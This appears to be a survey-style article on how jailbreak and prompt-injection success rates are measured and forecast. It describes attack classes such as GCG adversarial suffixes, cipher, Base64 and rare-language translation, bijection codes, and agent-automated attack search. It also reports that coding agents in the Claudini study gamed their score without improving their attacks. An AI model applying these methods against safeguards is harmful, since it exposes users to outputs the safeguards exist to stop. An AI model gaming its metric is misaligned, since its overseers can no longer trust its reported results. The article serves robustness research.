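# New attack classes and the forecasting of language-model robustness

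## How robustness is measured and what a robustness curve forecasts

The robustness of a language model is how well its safety rules hold when someone deliberately tries to get round them. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often they succeed. Some also fit curves to those counts to project how a larger model will hold up, or how much more an attacker could do with a bigger budget. These projections can be wrong because attackers invent new kinds of attack. Several times, a new kind has raised the measured success rate on an unchanged model from near zero to more than half of all requests.

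### Safety training and the attacks on it

A model that has only learned to continue text will help with almost anything. Developers therefore train it further to refuse requests for things like malware or weapons. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Those judgments vary and contain errors, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* notes, so this training does not guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests.

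In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked one eight-billion-parameter model at four stages of its training, using ready-made disguises for harmful requests. The raw model complied with every request within ten tries. After training on example answers, it complied with 50%. Two later stages, which trained the model on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers, raised the rate back to 90%.

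Attacks on this training take two main forms, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by whose intent the attacker is working against. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and the model obeys them when it reads that material for the user. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the underlying weakness as an old one in computer security, in which trusted instructions and untrusted data arrive in a single input with no clear line between them.

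### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). A tester takes a set of requests that the model ought to refuse, applies an attack to each, lets the model answer one or more times, and has a judge mark every answer as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. Then:

ASR = requests with at least one successful attempt ÷ all requests tested

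Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the fraction counts requests, not attacks. The fraction also depends on choices that a headline figure does not show.

The choice of judge distorts measured robustness the most. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. Its success rate was 96.0% under a rule that checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 final answers the team read from one target model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

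Smaller judging errors matter too. If a judge catches a share T of real successes and wrongly passes a share F of failures, then a model whose true rate is α will on average show

measured ASR = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models, so the measured success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

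The requests used to test robustness can be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity from one published set and found that answering them would clearly violate the developer's policy in only one case.

Measured robustness also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues note that when p is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance. Real requests vary more in difficulty than this formula assumes. When CAISI repeated a set of prompt injections 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had carried the same 57% chance, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them, so some tasks must have been far harder than others. Anthropic's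 February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, show a wider spread. Without extra safeguards, injections against the model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, no injection succeeded in 200 attempts.

Comparisons of attack success rates are misleading when one attack gets many more attempts than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues challenged a published claim that one attack beat another by 89% to 31%. The first attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the second had only one response per request.

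### Who the attacker is supposed to be

A success rate means little without a threat model, which is the statement of what an attacker can see, change and spend.

Robustness tests usually give the attacker one of two levels of access. With white-box access, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore calculate which small change to an input would shift the output most. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the responses. Nasr and colleagues add a setting in between, where the attacker also sees the scores that the model assigns to possible next words. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while customers of a hosted service normally have black-box access.

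Effort is harder to compare across methods, because a single attempt can take far more compute under one method than under another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure effort in arithmetic operations. Against a seven-billion-parameter model, a white-box attack that searches for effective text needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while the ready-made disguises needed about 23 trillion. After ten steps, the white-box attack had reached a 73% success rate, compared with 94% for the disguises. An attack that uses more compute is not necessarily stronger, so an evaluation needs to report both compute and success rate.

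The last distinction is whether the attacker responds to the defense. A static attack was fixed before the defense existed, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defense under test. The two give different results even on strong recent models. The research institute AI4I (2026) ran roughly 50,000 static attempts, using disguises such as ciphers and role-play, against each of two Anthropic models, and confirmed success in at most 0.2% of the attempts on either model. Nearly all the jailbreaks it confirmed came from adaptive attacks in which a second model rewrote its request after each refusal.

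### The ASR of a suite

Evaluators usually run a fixed set of attacks, called an attack suite, rather than a single attack. The natural score for a suite is the share of requests on which at least one of its attacks succeeds. If Sᵢ is the set of requests on which attack i succeeds, the suite's attack success rate (ASR) is the size of the union S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ divided by the number of requests, so a request that several attacks break counts only once.

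Taking the union makes a large difference even when the attacks are similar. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) calls the same quantity "union coverage" and computes it over variants of a single attack. On one model, the best variant succeeded on 17% of requests and all the variants together succeeded on 43%. For a different attack on a different model, the figures were 69% and 88%.

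Suite ASR is a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate, because that attacker can run every attack in the suite and may know others. Adding an attack cannot lower suite ASR, since a new attack can add requests to the union but cannot remove any. The lower bound depends on an accurate judge, because a lenient one counts failed attacks as successes. It also requires every attack in the suite to fit the threat model, since a successful white-box attack does not show what an attacker who can only send queries could do.

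In an invented example with 100 requests, attack A breaks 5 and attack B breaks 8, with 3 in common, so the suite breaks 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 and the score is 10%. Then somebody devises a new attack that breaks 60 requests, 6 of which were already broken. The suite now breaks 10 + 60 − 6 = 64, and the score rises to 64%. The model and its actual vulnerability have not changed, because the 54 additional requests were already breakable when the evaluator recorded 10%.

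Error bars would not have helped, because the usual 95% interval for 10 successes out of 100 is about 5% to 17%, far below 64%. The interval estimates how much the score might have varied with another sample of requests, using the same attacks A and B. Nobody drew A and B at random from the space of possible attacks, so we cannot use sampling theory to estimate how far the suite falls short of the best attacker.

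A discontinuity is a jump in the measured attack success rate (ASR) of an unchanged model when an attack class missing from the test suite is added. An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness by the same kind of method. The requests, the judge and the number of attempts must also stay fixed, because a change in any of them could cause the jump instead. Changing only the judge made the difference between a measured ASR of 2.7% and one of 96.0%.

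CAISI recorded a rise of similar size on a real system. Among the standard prompt injections in a public test framework, the strongest succeeded 11% of the time against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the test tasks to develop new attacks against that model. On the tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments that they were not designed for. Whether they count as a new class or as stronger versions of an old one depends partly on how classes are defined, but in either case the old suite was a poor guide to the model's robustness against them.

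*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) shows how much a score depends on the choice of attack suite. Fang, Zheng and colleagues ran 30 published attacks under identical conditions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% to 94%, with a mean of 29.5%. A suite built only from the attacks that GPT-5.1 fully resisted would have scored zero, and adding the strongest attack would have raised that score to at least 94%. They also note that a benchmark with a fixed list of attacks becomes more outdated with every paper published after its release.

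### Fitting a curve and extending it

A robustness curve is a fitted function that gives attack success rate (ASR) from another quantity, x. The simplest candidate is a power law, ASR = c × xᵃ. It is a straight line of slope a when both axes are logarithmic, and doubling x multiplies ASR by 2ᵃ. A rising power law cannot hold for every x, because it eventually exceeds 100%.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoid this by working with the odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. They fit

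log₁₀(ASR ÷ (1 − ASR)) = a × log₁₀(x) + b

where x is the attacker's computation. The slope a gives the return on spending: ten times the computation multiplies the odds by 10ᵃ. The intercept b sets the starting level, the log-odds at one unit of x. Converted back to an ordinary percentage, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, which flattens out as it nears 0% or 100%. When the success rate is small the odds and the rate are nearly equal, and the formula reduces to a power law with exponent a.

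With an invented slope of 0.5 and intercept of −2, the two curves run as follows.

| Budget x | Odds | ASR, log-odds line | ASR, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% | 1,000% |

An evaluator who stopped at a budget of 100 would have trouble telling these curves apart, and they disagree badly about what happens next.

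The horizontal axis of a robustness curve usually shows one of three quantities: the size of the target model, the attack budget in attempts or computation, or the capability gap between attacker and target. For best-of-N sampling, which resubmits random variations of a request until one works, published fits against attack budget follow a power law. To measure the capability gap, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, use models as attackers, convert both sides' scores on a knowledge benchmark to log-odds and take the difference. Their median line has a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79, which puts the attack success rate (ASR) at about 31% when attacker and target are equally capable.

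Researchers can hold back part of their data to check whether a fitted curve can be extended beyond the points it was fitted to. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports a sigmoid that was fitted to some configurations of an attack and predicted others with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, found that best-of-N success did not follow a fixed power law at budgets of around 10,000 attempts per request. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the fitted curve could not reproduce the measurements it was fitted to, because the attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests and only rarely for a long tail of others. The study therefore draws no conclusion beyond the 100 attempts it measured.

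### Three different forecasts

A curve that passes such checks can still support very different claims:

- **The same attack with more budget.** The model and the method stay fixed, and the attacker spends more.
- **The same attack on a new model.** The method stays fixed, and the target is larger, more capable or more recent.
- **Any attack at all.** The claim covers everything that the threat model permits, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

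A robustness claim forecasts security only if it covers every attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest possible attacker, and a real attacker does not have to use the methods in the test suite.

The other two claims are still useful and can be tested. Researchers can check a forecast about a larger budget by running the attack with that budget. They can also check a forecast about a new model by running the old attack on it once it is available, though this forecast carries an added risk because the developer may have trained the model differently from those used to produce the curve. There is no comparable check for attacks that do not exist yet. Holding back some of the known attacks is only a partial substitute, because somebody has already found those attacks.

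Because suite ASR is a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate, a correct forecast for a known attack can show that a model will be vulnerable, but not that it will be robust. If a curve correctly predicts that a known attack will reach 90% at a budget available to the attacker, the best attacker will reach at least 90%, whatever new attacks are invented. If it correctly predicts that the known attack will fall to 2%, the best attacker's success rate could still be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

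Most of the encouraging figures in circulation come from attacks that people ran, so they give only a lower bound on how often the best possible attack would succeed. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that the success rates of prompt injections had been declining, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Both results are evidence of progress against the attacks tested. They would be better evidence of security if those attacks had been tuned to each new model, but even then an untested attack could succeed more often.

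Panfilov and colleagues project that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability, provided that current attack methods remain representative. If that condition fails, the line still describes the four attacks they ran, but it does not cover a person using a new one.

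## Optimized suffixes, 2023 to 2026

The first jailbreaks of chatbots were stories and role-plays that people wrote by hand. Researchers also tried to find attacks by computer search, as they had done for a decade with image classifiers, where a tiny change to the pixels can make the model mislabel a picture. In the first half of 2023, equivalent searches over text mostly failed against language models with safety training, either because the training worked or because the searches were poor.

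### A search too weak to test the model

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, looked for a way to tell these explanations apart. They first ran two published white-box attacks on three models. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of the user's text, and it succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase. The stronger attack succeeded in 84% of attempts on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and 61% on a chat version of LLaMA, also without safety training. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training, neither attack succeeded in more than 8%.

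The team then built test cases with known solutions. For each case, they fed GPT-2 up to a million short texts and chose as the target an output that only about one text in a million produced. The attack had to find any text that produced the target. Brute force had already found one, so each failure meant the attack had missed a solution that existed. The stronger attack solved 11% of the cases and the weaker one 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the stronger attack solved 31% and the weaker one about 10%.

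The measured attack success rate (ASR) of a search is therefore a product of two things:

measured ASR = v × d

Here v is the share of requests for which a working input exists, and d is the share of those requests for which the search finds one. If d were 11% for Vicuna too, a measured ASR of 8% would mean that Vicuna was vulnerable on about 73% of requests. This is only an illustration, because the test cases used GPT-2 and harmless target words, and nobody knows d for Vicuna. Without an estimate of d, an ASR of 8% is compatible with any v from 8% to 100%.

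Attacks through images made a high v more plausible. Carlini and colleagues attacked several open models that accept both images and text, and every attack succeeded. One of these models, MiniGPT-4, feeds images into an unmodified copy of Vicuna, so the same language model that had resisted the text attacks produced toxic text when attacked through images. Images are easier to search because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, while text can only change by whole tokens. The result did not prove that some sequence of ordinary tokens would have the same effect on Vicuna, but the team conjectured that one would and predicted that a better text search might succeed.

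### Greedy coordinate gradient

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a better search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Carlini and Nasr were again among the co-authors. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a compliant answer likely when added to the end of a harmful request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. The search needs white-box access because it uses the model's parameters to judge which changes to the suffix are worth trying. It can also look for a universal jailbreak, a single suffix that works on many requests.

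Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier searches on two open models, giving each search the same number of steps. Each search developed a single suffix on 25 harmful requests. In the table below, "new requests" is the share of 100 other harmful requests on which that suffix worked. "Exact text" is a harder test that required the model to reproduce a given harmful sentence word for word.

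| Search (year) | Vicuna, new requests | Llama 2, new requests | Vicuna, exact text | Llama 2, exact text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA (2021) | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ (2023) | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt (2020) | 98% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| GCG (2023) | 98% | 84% | 88% | 57% |

GBDA was one of the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues had run in June. A suite of GBDA and PEZ would have scored below 10% on both models, and adding GCG would have raised the score to at least 98% on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. These scores use the same models, requests and judging, so comparing them is much more reliable than comparing the 8% from June with the 98% from July, which came from tests with different goals.

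When the suite includes AutoPrompt, a search method that was already three years old, GCG adds almost nothing on Vicuna, and the jump on Llama 2 shrinks to 49 points. AutoPrompt did so well partly because Zou and colleagues ran it with the rest of their own approach, including their search objective. Much of the gain on Vicuna therefore came from giving an older search method a better objective.

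Zou and colleagues' method makes only small changes to published ones, and they ask why nobody had tried it earlier. They suspect that earlier researchers were mainly trying to fool text classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to preserve the meaning of the text, so adding gibberish proves little. Language models capable enough to make harmful answers a worthwhile target had also only just appeared. If they are right, success rates before July 2023 were low partly because researchers were interested in other problems, and extrapolating from those rates would have meant assuming that their interests would not change.

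### Transfer to closed models

GCG cannot search for suffixes directly on commercial models because their parameters are secret. Zou and colleagues found suffixes on small open models and tried them on the commercial ones. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of several suffixes worked. Across 388 requests, the success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 46.9% on GPT-4. Without a suffix, the models complied with 0% to 8% of the requests. These figures are now out of date. The team told the developers about the attack before publishing it.

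Transfer also made it harder to decide which attacks fit a threat model. In early 2023, an evaluator of a hosted model could reasonably have excluded all white-box searches. After July 2023, excluding them would have meant missing an attack that worked through the ordinary chat window, because the attacker could run the white-box search on a different model.

Claude 2 complied with only 2.1% of the requests. Zou and colleagues were wary of interpreting this as robustness. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so suffixes found on Vicuna may work better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, and a filter in Claude's chat interface seemed to block some requests before the model answered. The 2.1% measures how well suffixes found on other models transferred to Claude 2, and it could be low because d in the formula above was low.

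The same doubt applies to later results with GCG, which became a standard attack in scaling studies. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ran it on three open models with between half a billion and 20 billion parameters, and found that the success rate fell as size rose. The paper suggests that larger models are harder to search, which concerns d and leaves the question of v open. The three models also came from different developers, so they differed in more than size. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) found that the success rate depends on where in the request the optimized text sits, so a test that always puts it at the end can understate how often the same search could succeed.

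### Agents that write the search

By 2026 there were many methods related to GCG. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) collected 33 search methods published since 2019, 26 of them from 2024 or later. They tested most of the methods with the same amount of computation on the same task, making a model produce a random piece of text. The score is a loss, which measures how improbable the target text still is at the end of the search. Lower is better, and zero means the model is certain to produce the target.

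Averaged over five models, GCG scored 4.43 and the best of its successors 3.23. When the team adjusted GCG's settings with a standard tuning program, its score improved to 3.26. On this test, almost three years of published changes improved the score about as much as retuning GCG did. The test is somewhat unfair to the successors, because the team removed any components specific to jailbreaking. The result still suggests that many evaluations with off-the-shelf GCG used a weaker attack than they could have.

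The team then gave the library to AI coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An agent read the existing methods and their scores, wrote a new method, ran it and checked the result, repeating this for roughly a hundred rounds. The best methods it wrote averaged 1.85 on the five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method from the library.

These gains carried over to real attacks. Against one safeguard model, which screens messages for harmful content, the best agent-written method succeeded 80% of the time and the best earlier method 48%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 100% and 82%. The second result is more impressive because the agents had never worked on that model or on prompt injection. They had developed their methods on smaller, unrelated models using random text.

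Access to the library lowered the agents' best loss from 2.12 to 0.12. The best published method scored 3.78 with its default settings and 1.70 after automatic tuning, so agents without the library did better than the default version but worse than the tuned one.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that most of the agents' new versions only changed the settings of an earlier version. The larger improvements mostly came from combining two or more published methods. New ideas were rare, and the main ones were ways of getting a stuck search moving again. Two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, separately arrived at the same combination of published methods, and their versions differed only in the settings.

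The agents needed monitoring because they could raise their scores without improving their attacks. In one run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements and began to game the score, for instance by starting each search from the previous search's answer. This pushed the training loss close to zero but did not increase success on held-out requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a shortcut of its own within eight attempts. The quality of an automated search for attacks depends on the test that scores it, so the team relied on held-out targets to identify real progress.

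### A new class or progress within one

Claudini's methods belong to the attack class that GCG made famous. Like the methods in the library, they optimize a short piece of text against a model's parameters and exploit the same weakness, so the rises from 48% to 80% and from 82% to 100% are progress within that class.

GCG is harder to classify. Zou and colleagues call it a new class of attack, but also say that its parts had appeared before in similar forms. On a strict reading, it belongs to a family that goes back at least to 2019. But for anyone whose test suite contained only GBDA and PEZ, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from near zero one month to a large majority the next, as one would expect from a new class.

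The size of the jump an attack causes therefore depends on how much of the model's vulnerability the old suite had already uncovered, not on how novel the attack is. A modest change to a known method can cause an enormous jump if every search in the suite was slightly too weak to find anything. If the suite already breaks nearly every request, even an original attack can cause no jump. GCG had few original ideas, so a forecaster who watched only for those would have missed it.

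Progress that comes from recombining published methods should be easier to anticipate. When two agents start from the same library and reach the same combination, it suggests that others could have found it too. An evaluator can therefore run such agents before publishing a score and report how well the attack class performs after a serious effort to improve it. Panfilov and colleagues want this to be the minimum test for any new defense, and argue that robustness claims are not credible if the defense cannot survive such a search. Nasr and colleagues had already made a similar case by retesting published defenses with stronger searches. These searches do not establish an upper limit on how well attacks outside the library could perform.

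### How automation changes the pace

Agents were much worse at this in early 2025. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from that time could break 75 defenses for image classifiers. An attack counted as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the 24 defenses that came from a teaching course and had code written to be easy to follow, but only 13% of the 51 implementations from real research code. The best model on the real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 21%.

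Most of the failures came from trouble with the code rather than a lack of ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defenses running in a usable form, and it could compute the gradients that a white-box attack uses for only 22. No model broke any of the 16 defenses that relied on an obsolete version of a software library. An attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defense, so price was not an obstacle. Giving the agent a published paper that explained how to break the defense did not help much. A year later, the agents in Claudini reached a loss of 0.12 with access to earlier methods and 2.12 without it. The tasks are not the same, and Claudini made its agents' work much easier by supplying working code, but agents had clearly become able to use what earlier researchers had written.

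Claudini's methods need the target's parameters, but other systems have automated the invention of attacks that need only a chat window. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent rewrite an entire attack program over many rounds. To see where the gains came from, they ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. In the later rounds, the success rate averaged 46% for the version that could change only numerical settings, 64% for the one that could also add new attack templates to a library, and 79% for the one that could rewrite anything.

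A tester who only tunes known attacks would have reached only the first of those numbers. But the unrestricted agent's new techniques were mostly combinations of ones it had started with. The project's two sets of attacks cost $116 and took about 15 hours to produce. On models the agent had not used during development, one of the sets succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the strongest existing benchmark.

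*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 47 published jailbreaks, many of which had stopped working well on recent models. Its agent improved 44 of them and raised the average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The agent also combined pairs of attacks and devised others without an assigned starting point. The three best combinations and the three best freely devised attacks all scored at least 96% on the models used in development. On new requests, and with three unfamiliar models added, the combinations averaged 85% and the freely devised attacks 72%. Three of each is too few to be conclusive, but as in Claudini, recombination appeared to give more dependable gains.

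Progress within a known class thus now takes little time and few resources, but none of these studies shows an agent discovering a wholly new class. Panfilov and colleagues consider their result a lower bound and attribute the lack of novelty partly to their setup, which required the agent to run a complete attack to test each idea. A human researcher can explore ideas before they are fully formed. The shortage of new ideas in early 2026 may not be a lasting limit.

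Automation could change when jumps happen even if people keep supplying the new ideas. The main parts of GCG existed for up to three years before anyone combined them effectively. Agents that can read a whole literature and try a hundred combinations would probably have done this much sooner. If so, attacks on a new weakness will go from a feeble first demonstration to success on most requests faster than before, and old attacks that testers have dismissed may return. But evaluators can use the same agents, so they could find more of these jumps in their own tests before an attacker does.

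OpenAI trained an automated attacker by reinforcement learning to find new prompt injections against its browser agent. Its later system, GPT-Red, learns alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns rewards for causing failures, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing their tasks. According to OpenAI, stronger defenders force GPT-Red to find stronger and more varied attacks. Automation can also improve the defenses themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. The best of these beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents worked toward public benchmarks, which cover only known attacks.

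OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that such training can still leave a model highly vulnerable to other attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red in the model's training, and according to The Hacker News (2026) the company reported in July that the model failed a direct prompt-injection benchmark one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. In October, Ma and colleagues let coding agents choose freely among their evolved jailbreaks, and the agents broke GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 test requests with at most ten queries each. The results are compatible because they concern different attacks, but the improvement against prompt injection did not indicate how vulnerable the model was to jailbreaks.

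## Encodings, ciphers and rare languages

GCG searches for text that breaks a model. Other attacks skip the search and only change the form of a harmful request, for example by putting it into a cipher or a language that few people use online. These attacks work only if the model can understand the altered request, so a more capable model can be easier to attack. This makes it harder to fit a curve of attack success rate (ASR) against capability.

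### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced these attacks to a gap between pretraining and safety training. In pretraining, a model reads a wide range of text and learns many ways of writing, including some that nobody intended to teach it. Safety training uses much less data and covers fewer of those forms. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization and distinguish it from competing objectives, where a jailbreak sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, as many role-plays do.

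They tested the idea with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety tests and labelled every answer by hand.

| Model | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the three, did best because it could not follow the encoded requests. A popular role-play jailbreak reversed the ranking of the two OpenAI models, succeeding on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against GPT-4. Whether more capable models seemed more robust therefore depended on the attack used.

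The results for GPT-4 and Claude differ by one request out of only 32, but the gap between both and GPT-3.5 Turbo is too large to attribute to chance. Wei and colleagues could not see the developers' training data, so their evidence for the mechanism is indirect. GPT-4 gave unclear answers to 62% of requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and the mechanism led them to suggest that a successor might read the cipher reliably and so become vulnerable to it.

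### Ciphers and translation in 2023

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, first checked which codes a model could use. People read 50 answers for each code and marked whether they were natural and relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo could use only one of four English codes, and gave valid answers in it 48% of the time. GPT-4 could use all four, and gave valid answers 24% to 100% of the time, depending on the code. The team then tested 11 kinds of unsafe request. With the most effective English code, 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were unsafe, compared with 72.1% of GPT-4's.

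In one condition, the instructions referred to a cipher, but the requests and answers were in ordinary language. In English, 70.9% of GPT-4's answers to crime-related requests were unsafe, about as many as with the real codes. All these conditions also included sample unsafe answers, but those alone produced only 1.0% unsafe answers. Much of the effect may therefore have come from the cipher framing, which looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization.

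Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, ran a cleaner test that used translation with no other jailbreak text. They translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with a public translation service that cost two cents per thousand characters. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. It complied with 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The same measure gave 22% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11% for four with a lot, so having four attempts per request does not explain the high rate for low-resource languages.

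The model's reading ability mattered among the low-resource languages too. Attacks using only Zulu succeeded on 53% of requests and those using only Guarani on 16%, and about two thirds of the answers to Guarani requests were unclear. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request back into English. Yong and colleagues did not count such answers as successes, but they counted any on-topic engagement, however poor the advice. Their 79% success rate might be lower under the stricter judge that Nguyen and colleagues later used.

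Yong and colleagues also reran the Base64 attack, and it worked on only 0.2% of requests. Wei and colleagues had measured 34% on GPT-4 a few months before. The two teams used different requests, but a drop that large suggests that OpenAI had defended against Base64 in the meantime, as Yong and colleagues suspected, although the attack in Zulu still worked.

### Codes made up on the spot

Huang, Li and Tang (2024) showed in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that ciphers absent from the pretraining data can work if the attacker teaches them to the model within the conversation. Yuan and colleagues had concluded 14 months earlier that such ciphers cannot work. The attacker generates the codes at random, can make them easier or harder to suit the target, and can try a new one whenever the last one fails.

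Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11 published encodings together succeeded on 20.9% of 320 requests. Random codes, with up to 20 tries per request, succeeded on 86.3%. An evaluator using only the known encodings would have missed most of the model's vulnerability. Some of the increase comes from the extra tries, since repeated sampling more than doubled the success rate on every model, but one random code still did better than the 11 known encodings combined on most of the models.

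The team then tested codes of varying difficulty on two smaller models. With easy codes, the models understood the request and gave a stock refusal. With very hard ones, they produced gibberish. The attack worked best in between, where the models could still follow the code but refused less often.

Huang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable. In a test on 35 requests, the most capable model in a family had the highest peak attack success rate and kept more of its general knowledge while using the code. On the full set of 320 requests, however, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Claude 3 Haiku than against the larger Claude 3 Opus (82.1% and 78.1%), and more often against GPT-4o-mini than against GPT-4o (64.1% and 59.1%). The safer conclusion is that stronger models can follow harder codes and give more useful answers in them, which makes each successful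 attack more dangerous.

They also offer a different explanation, which they call computational overload. Translating to and from a difficult code may use so much of the model's limited computation that it recognizes harm less well. Adding the code to the training data should fix the problem if the cause is missing data, but if the cause is overload, an attacker can respond to a more capable model with a harder code. One of their own results fits the overload explanation poorly. Using a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solely to screen the conversation lowered the success rate by only 10 percentage points from 73.8%, even though that copy did not have to write an answer. It did still have to decode the text.

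### A curve that changes direction

The basic pattern fits in a short formula. For a fixed code,

ASR = r × (1 − s)

where r is the share of encoded requests that the model can read and answer, and s is the share of those that it refuses. Better reading raises ASR and better refusal lowers it. ASR keeps rising with ability for as long as r grows by a larger percentage than 1 − s shrinks.

The following invented example shows five models of increasing ability facing the same code.

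| Ability | Can read (r) | Refuses what it can read (s) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| 4 | 99% | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

A log-odds line fitted to the three weakest models forecasts an attack success rate (ASR) of about 99% for the strongest model, but the true figure is 2%. A line fitted to the three strongest forecasts over 99% for the weakest, which actually has an ASR of 5%. Both lines fit their own data fairly well, but they slope the wrong way on the other side of the ASR peak.

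No single study follows one code through the whole rise and fall. The Base64 results come closest, at 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 34% for GPT-4 and then 0.2% for GPT-4 a few months later. Both GPT-4 figures are for the same model line, so the fall probably came from added safeguards and had little to do with greater ability. A model's ability to read codes tends to grow with its general ability, but refusal depends on what the developer chose to train or filter. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) found a similar irregularity among DeepSeek models, where the 8-billion-parameter model was more robust than those with 7, 14 and 32 billion, and suggests that training procedures may matter more than size.

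Attackers can also switch to harder codes. A harder code's success rate peaks at a higher level of model ability, so the success rate of a whole suite can stay high while that of every older code in it falls. Huang and colleagues found settings that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not learn, and expected future models to learn them.

### Codes and languages in 2026

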